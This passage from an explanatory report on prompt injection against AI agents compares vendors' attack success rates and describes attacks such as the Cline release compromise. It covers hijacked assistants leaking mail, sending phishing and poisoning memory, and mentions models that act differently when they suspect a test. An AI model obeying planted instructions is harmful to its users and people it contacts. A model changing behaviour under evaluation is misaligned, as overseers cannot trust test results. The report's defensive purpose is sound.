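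Both this study and the later competition tested GPT-5. Attacks succeeded in 90.2% of the study's cases when the model chose each step as it went, but in the competition it carried out the harmful action in about 1–3% of attempts. The study used finished attacks while the competition counted drafts, and the two also differed in the tools, the kinds of harm and the position of the planted text. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences, so the two results don't establish a "true" rate for GPT-5. The study added no defences and doesn't report how many of the ordinary requests the agents completed, so it measures bare models rather than products.

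### What developers report

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, uses a benchmark developed by Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results. Attackers succeed against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 20.0% within 15 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026) says the test included 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It also reports a separate browser test, in which 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 alone and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's product safeguards on.

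OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look very different from Anthropic's. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, whose direct injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts. The model also scores above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that, in the system card, attacks succeed more often through tools and outside content than through the chat. For someone connecting an assistant to a mailbox, the tool rates are the relevant ones. In the card for its later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims better resistance to jailbreaks, which is different from resistance to hijacking.

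Google has published less. In a comparison from June 2026, VentureBeat found no injection benchmark in the safety documents for the Gemini 3 models, and Gavish's account of Google's defences in Workspace gave no success rate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026 Gray Swan measured a 2.3% chance of hijacking the newer Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks, the best result on its tracker. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3%.

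| Model | Test | Attempts behind the figure | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, with product safeguards | Not stated | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's direct attacks | 1 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | Up to 15 | 2.3% |

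Only the two 15-attempt results in Anthropic's card, 2.0% and 20.0%, can be compared directly. The Gemini figure shouldn't be added to that comparison, even though Gray Swan ran a test with the same number of attempts. The tracker ranks Anthropic's models just behind 2.3%, but Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July, so either the tracker covers different Claude models or its set of attacks has changed.

The other rows differ in who was attacking. In a copy of the competition's test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human attackers had succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI then trained its newer models against GPT-Red's attacks. The 0.05% is evidence that this training worked, but it covers only direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by the same attacker used in its training.

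Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is operating, so a buyer can't judge the risk of a screen-operating agent from coding results alone. SuperAlign, a small blog that summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, lists no successful attacks in 200 attempts on a coding agent. For an agent that clicks and types on a screen, it lists success rates of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Product safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

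A low percentage may also describe how often single attacks work, rather than the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each simulated environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks worked against Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be much larger.

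The zero failures in Anthropic's newer browser test are weaker evidence than The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, an agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still show no failures in about one in 20 such tests. But the scenarios are not a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the testers left out.

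Newer models are also harder to test because they may recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might be more careful in an artificial inbox than in a real one.

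### Assuming the hijack has already happened

An assumed-hijack test avoids most of these problems because its result doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Assuming a hijack also fits OpenAI's view, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*, that injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Tiffany and colleagues made the same assumption when they checked which attacks Sapien's policies would still let through.

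The tester works through these steps:

1. Write down one request and the permissions in force while the assistant carries it out.
2. Suppose that the attacker chooses every call the model makes and every word it shows the user, for as long as those permissions last.
3. For each tool, list the most harmful calls that the software outside the model would accept, alone and in combination with other tools.
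4. Send those calls to a test account by hand or from a script, to confirm that the software refuses what it should.
5. Rate the harm of everything that gets through.

Step 4 needs no language model or attack text. The tester uses the assistant's credentials to ask the mail service to send a message. This would expose, for instance, a host that relies on Gmail's permission for drafts to prevent sending. The result is also more stable than a success rate. If the checker refuses guests on a calendar event today, it will keep refusing them until somebody changes the rule.

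The table shows the assistant's permissions for the morning's request, which was to summarise the inbox and enter the dentist appointment. Before the cuts, the assistant has all its tools. Afterwards, it can read unread mail and create one event, without guests, on a calendar that only the user can see.

| Tool | Worst action before the cuts | Worst action after |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Send a login code to the attacker | Read private messages, with no way to send them |
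| Files | Email the user's documents to the attacker | No access |
| Contacts | Send everyone a phishing message in the user's name | No access |
| Calendar | Put private text in an event and invite the attacker | Add one false appointment |
| Links | Send private data in a web address, or launch another app | No access |
| Home devices | Open the windows at a time when the calendar shows the user is away | No access |
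| The summary itself | Mislead the user | Mislead the user |

The entry for the windows combines two tools. A window that opens at random is of little use to a burglar, but an assistant that can also read the calendar could open it when the user is likely to be out. Testing each tool separately would therefore underestimate the risk of both.

After the cuts, the summary is probably the most dangerous thing left. An attacker could use it to leave out an urgent message or give the user a false phone number for their bank. Dziemian and colleagues used a similar case in their competition, in which a planted email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The cut-down assistant can't mark messages as read, so the message would at least still show as unread in the inbox. The table assumes the chat window blocks outside images and links.

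The result changes if the user also wants the assistant to send the practice's registration form. The tester then adds an entry to the list, "sends the form to the attacker, if the user approves". The tester should treat the confirmation prompt as a partial barrier, because people often approve harmful requests. The tester may also find that the policy limits which tool the assistant can use but not which file it can send. A hijacked assistant could then ask to send the user's tax return, which the designer can prevent by allowing only the form.

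An assumed-hijack test can miss actions the tester doesn't imagine, as Miggo's calendar leak showed, or actions that depend on surrounding software the tester doesn't fully understand, as EchoLeak showed. The tester can reduce both risks by asking someone who didn't design the system to list what a hijacked assistant could do. The list won't show how likely each action is, so for actions the design still allows, such as giving a misleading summary, the designer also needs to know how often attacks succeed.

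### The same success rate with different harm

Suppose that the full assistant and the cut-down one use the same model, and that 2% of attacks succeed against each. Suppose also that the user puts the worst outcome for the full assistant, a stolen account, at $10,000, and the worst for the cut-down one, a wasted trip to a false appointment, at $50. Counting only the worst outcome, the expected harm of one attempt is

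full assistant: 0.02 × $10,000 = $200

cut-down assistant: 0.02 × $50 = $1

To reduce the full assistant's expected loss to $1 by improving the model alone, its developer would have to lower the attack success rate from 2% to 0.01%. Even if every attack succeeded, the cut-down assistant's expected loss would be $50, a quarter of the full assistant's $200. The dollar amounts are invented. Someone who might miss a contract deadline because of a false summary would set the $50 much higher, and might read the inbox themselves on important days.

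The comparison works only if the tester gives each design attacks whose goals its permissions allow. If the goal remains "send out a login code", attacks on the cut-down assistant succeed 0% of the time because it can't send mail, even though its model is just as easy to steer as before. The permissions do protect the user, but only until the user reconnects outgoing mail. A vendor who credits the 0% to the model is misleading the customer.

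It therefore makes sense to do the assumed-hijack test first, remove permissions the task doesn't need, and then measure how often attacks achieve the goals that are still possible. The designer should run ordinary requests at the same time to find out what the cuts have broken. The designer should also measure success rates again when the model changes, and repeat both tests when a tool is added or a setting changes.

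### Reading a vendor's claim

When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The published figures support his claim, but someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox to Opus 5 needs more than a ranking. The four questions below apply to any such claim; Opus 5 is the example here.

1. Did the attackers adapt? Look for people or programs that wrote new attacks against this model, with the same safeguards that customers get. The 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5 come from a set of 1,130 existing attacks, so they show how it handles known methods better than how it would handle someone studying it for a month.
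2. How many attempts did they have? One attempt is too few for a mailbox that anyone can write to. Gray Swan's test allowed up to 15. For a hundred attempts at 0.2% each, the formula for independent attempts gives 18%, which is a rough guess and no substitute for a measurement.
3. Which tools were connected, and which safeguards were on? A result for coding doesn't carry over to a logged-in browser or a set of window controls. The zero in 129 browser scenarios applies to Anthropic's own safeguards. A developer who builds an assistant on the bare model should start from the 3.7%, and test it with the tools they plan to connect.
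4. How useful was the assistant under the same settings? Ask for the share of ordinary tasks it completed, both with and without attacks. Neither the 2.0% nor the zero contains this information. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused no more legitimate requests after its training against GPT-Red, though a customer would still want to see how many inbox summaries it finishes when one of the emails is hostile.

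## Finding, stopping and undoing a hijack

Success rates in tests don't show how often attackers target real users. The evidence on real attacks consists of researchers' demonstrations, planted instructions found in public places, tools that criminals advertise, and a few confirmed cases of harm. Only the confirmed cases show that an attacker has succeeded against someone who hadn't agreed to a test.

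### What is known of real attacks

Demonstrations are easy to find, including the Gemini window attack, EchoLeak and a later attack on ChatGPT by the security company Check Point. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how Check Point made ChatGPT fetch email from a connected Gmail account and pass it to a session on a different account. The data travelled through an internal service that both accounts' isolated workspaces could reach. OpenAI has since closed that path.

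Researchers have also searched for instructions that other people planted. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) and Google searched web pages. Nakibly and Babo (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026) searched GitHub for text that an agent receives but people can't see on the page.

| Study | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two internet-scanning services | Matched 3,963 phrases, then checked the matches by hand | 15,387 planted instructions, 13 of which sought data |
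| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | Matched phrases, then used Gemini and human reviewers | No total; malicious cases rose 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments | Extracted hidden text, filtered it with two models, then reviewed what was left by hand | 2,281 texts aimed at AI, 43 of which were attacks |

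More than half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Others told AI crawlers not to copy a page. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise such pages, the models followed the instructions in at most 8% of cases.

The GitHub figures also depended heavily on checking by hand. A model had labelled 1,019 of the texts in the final review as attacks, but Nakibly and Babo confirmed only 32 of them and found 11 more under other labels. The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 19 targeted projects run by six large technology companies, and 19 were attempts to steal an agent's secrets. The average rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a prominent target.

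None of these studies searched private mailboxes. Barracuda, an email security company, has found phishing emails with hidden instructions for the recipient's assistant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The instructions could make the assistant describe the email as urgent, so the user opens it. This works even on an assistant that can only write summaries. Barracuda didn't say how widespread these emails were.

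Attackers' aims can also sound more alarming than their results. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a reviewer in use. Unit 42 rates the severity of attacks by what the attacker wanted. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals are developing and advertising injection tools on closed forums, and Proofpoint expects planted calendar invitations to follow. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that some sellers charge a subscription. The sellers evidently expect buyers, but their advertisements are not proof that the tools work.

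### A case with victims

The clearest case of harm involves Cline, an AI coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public software registry. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, the company set up an agent running on Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone could open an issue, and the agent could run commands, so a stranger could get it to run code by putting instructions in an issue's title. An attacker could then use storage shared with the nightly release process to reach the credentials for publishing Cline.

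On 17 February 2026, somebody used one of those credentials to publish an altered version that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. The altered version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to a blog quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The title implies 4,000 separate machines, which the download count alone doesn't establish.

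The unauthorised release certainly happened, and a hijack probably led to it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the credential but does not trace the theft itself. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the theft to a GitHub issue whose title contained planted instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still describes the injection as "reportedly" exploited. Nakibly and Babo's method would not have counted this attack, because the title was visible.

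None of these sources documents an attacker reaching a household user's mail or home through an assistant. But a victim might never find out, because a hijacked assistant can complete the user's request and leave the attacker's action out of its answer. In Check Point's demonstration, the only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" notice, according to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*.

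### Records that reveal a hijack

Suppose that this morning's request for a summary and a dentist appointment went wrong, and the assistant emailed the user's tax return to a stranger. If the assistant acts under the user's name, the mail service's access log might look like this:

```
09:02:11  user@example.com  read 14 messages   allowed
09:02:19  user@example.com  sent 1 message     allowed
```

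Nothing here is unusual. The account is correct, the credentials are valid, and people often send an email after reading their inbox. The host has the information that the mail service lacks, and could keep a fuller record:

```
Request:      summarise the inbox and enter the dentist appointment
Read before:  14 messages, including one from a new sender
Call:         send_email(recipient=unknown address, file=tax_return.pdf)
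Permission:   send mail, granted in March, no end date
Approval:     none
```

The call looks suspicious when compared with the request, since neither a summary nor an appointment requires sending a tax return. The call's arguments show what leaked and who received it. Investigators can look for the planted text in the messages the assistant read before the call, and the permission the call used is the one to withdraw. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to log prompts, tool calls, approvals and the data sources an assistant has used.

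The host should save the content exactly as the model received it. In one attack that Nakibly and Babo found, a GitHub issue looked like an ordinary bug report, but its raw text contained hidden instructions to copy an access token. Someone who investigated by reading the page would have missed them. Saving only a link to the original isn't enough either, because the sender of an invitation, for example, may be able to change or cancel it later.

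Ordinary software should store these records where a hijacked assistant can't edit or delete them. They will contain private mail, which makes them worth stealing. A household could keep full copies for a few weeks and only the list of calls after that, but an attack discovered later would then be harder to trace.

### A separate identity for the assistant

Giving the assistant its own identity would improve the mail service's log as well. The second line would then name "assistant for user@example.com" as the sender. A user who doesn't remember sending anything at 09:02 could see that the assistant did it, and wouldn't have to suspect a stolen password.

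The user could also cut off the assistant without losing access to the account, and the mail service could apply stricter rules to the assistant than to the user, such as raising an alarm whenever the assistant writes to someone new. Some services already record which connected application made a request. An assistant in a logged-in browser is harder to separate from the user because they share the same session.

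If an assistant acts under its own identity, a legitimate email and a hijacked one would both appear under its name. To tell whether the user or an attacker was behind a call, an investigator still needs the user's request and the content the assistant read before making the call.

Cline's investigation shows how to make that comparison. npm had accepted the altered release because the credential was valid, so Rizwan and his colleagues checked published versions against the source code. For other distribution channels, they also checked versions against records of authorised release runs. A household user can similarly check whether each message the assistant sent matches a request, and look for an explanation for any that doesn't.

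### What to do, in order

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists containment, replacing access tokens, reviewing access and communication as parts of a response plan. For the household assistant, the steps would be:

1. Disconnect the assistant's tools and revoke its access tokens. Close the windows and switch off the boiler by hand. Don't ask the assistant to clean up, because the planted text may still be in its context. If a login code leaked, also change the account's password and sign out every session.
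2. Preserve the records. Save the conversation, the list of tool calls, and the original messages or events with their hidden text. Disconnect the assistant's account instead of deleting it, since deletion may destroy the evidence.
3. Find and remove the planted item. Start with what the assistant read before the first call that nobody requested, then look for copies in mail, files and the calendar. The sender's name may not help: in the phishing email that Barracuda analysed, the "From" and "To" addresses were the same.
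4. Inspect long-term memory and scheduled tasks. Delete anything that came from the planted item, including tasks set to run after the tools are connected again.
5. Check mail rules, shared events and files, and sent messages. A rule that forwards mail runs on the mail service and continues after the assistant is disconnected. Sharing settings stay in force too.
6. Warn the people reached. Tell anyone who received a message from the hijacked assistant not to open its links or act on it, and tell people whose private information leaked. If the assistant changed payment details, phone the payee on a number from an old invoice.
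7. Reconnect with fewer permissions. Begin with the narrowest setting that does the job, and leave out the permission the attacker used unless a task clearly needs it.

Cline failed at the first step. The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February. Staff then removed the vulnerable workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. But they deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page they checked showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. The unauthorised release came eight days later.

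Cline now tests the credential itself after revoking it, according to Rizwan. The test should use the host's connection directly, without running the model on the old conversation. A household user usually can't run such a test, but can ask the assistant's provider to confirm the revocation and then check the mail service's log for further access.

The period to check is usually longer than the visible incident. The altered version of Cline was available for eight hours, but the company audited releases from the 58 days between introducing the agent and the attack. For the household assistant, the search should go back at least to when the planted item arrived. If nobody knows when that was, it should go back to when the assistant first had access to the item's source.

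Cline also removed its AI agents for sorting issues, and says that any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands. That means more work for the staff who sort issues. If the household assistant went back to read-only mail access, the user would have to send the dentist's form themselves.

### When memory has been altered

Deleting a planted email doesn't remove any notes the assistant has already saved from it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a document can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Chu calls this a production incident but describes it without naming a victim, so it is better evidence that such a delay is possible than of how often it happens.

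A planted email might, for example, make the assistant save a false phone number for the user's bank:

- On Monday, the assistant summarises the inbox and saves the number.
- On Tuesday, the user notices the strange email and deletes it.
- Three weeks later, the user asks for the bank's number, and the assistant gives the false one from memory.

The record of the last conversation would contain no outside message, only a saved note that appears to be the user's own. The note can be traced only if the host recorded when the assistant saved it and what the assistant had read beforehand. The user can then delete every note that depends on the email. Without such a record, it is safer to clear the memory and re-enter the important preferences, although this also deletes useful notes.

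The assistant may also have copied the false number into a file or a calendar event. If the user clears the memory but leaves the file, the assistant can read the number there and save it to memory again. The search therefore has to cover everything the assistant wrote after reading the planted item. Restoring a backup of the memory helps only if it was made before the attack.

### What recovery can undo

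The steps above can reverse some harms completely, while others leave something behind that the user can't recover.

| Harm | Reversibility | What the user can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light switched on | Reversible | Switch it off | A little wasted electricity |
| A deleted event | Reversible | Restore it | Nothing, if the user notices before the event |
| A sent invitation | Partly reversible | Cancel the event | Whatever the guests have read |
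| A shared file | Partly reversible | Stop sharing it | Copies other people have made |
| A stolen account | Partly reversible | Regain control and cancel open sessions | What the intruder read or sent |
| Leaked mail | Irreversible | Warn the people affected | The attacker's copy |
| Entry through an opened window | Irreversible | Close the window and call the police | Injury, fear or stolen property |

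Delay can make a harm harder to undo. Restoring a deleted calendar event is easy, but pointless once the user has missed the appointment. A boiler is easy to switch off, but a user who is away for a fortnight won't do so if they don't know it is on. Prompt notices and good records are therefore most useful while the user can still act on them.

The owner of a leaked credential can make it worthless by revoking or changing it. Cline had eight days in which revoking the right token would have prevented the unauthorised release. A login code leaves the user much less time, since an attacker may use it within minutes. Changing credentials doesn't help with a leaked private letter or medical result, because whoever received it can still read it.

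Prevention has to be strongest for outgoing mail, guest invitations, links and window controls, because these can send private data out or let someone into the home. The user can give the assistant more freedom with the lights and a private calendar, as long as the host reports each change soon enough for the user to reverse it.
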